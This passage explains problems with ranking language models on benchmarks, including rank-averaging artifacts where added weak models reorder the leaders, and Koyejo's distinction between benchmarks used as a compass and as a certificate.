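Hardt himself doubts that the stability extends to language models. Developers train them on different and mostly secret data, so a worse model may rank higher because its training prepared it better for the test. He recommends giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it measures how good a model could become with further training rather than how good it is now.

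Another problem with combined rankings is that adding weak models can reorder the leaders, even when the leaders' answers stay the same. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank on three tests. Model A comes first and B second on two of them, and B comes first and A second on the third, so A leads overall. Then someone adds two weak models that come last on the first two tests but land between B and A on the third. A falls to fourth place on that test, and B takes the overall lead. Hardt reports that this can happen on popular benchmarks.

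Even a perfectly stable ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass and using it as a certificate. A compass can help developers improve a model even if the score has no fixed meaning. A certificate has to justify trusting the model in a particular use, so the level of the score has to mean something. Koyejo thinks that defenders and critics of benchmarks often misunderstand each other because they have different purposes in mind.

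Mistakes in the two uses also affect different people. A developer misled by a ranking wastes some training time, but if an unfit system is certified, its users suffer the consequences. The accounting firm can protect itself by trying the top few models on old tax returns that its staff have already checked. A regulator often has to decide before a system is in use, based on evidence from developers who know which test they need to pass.
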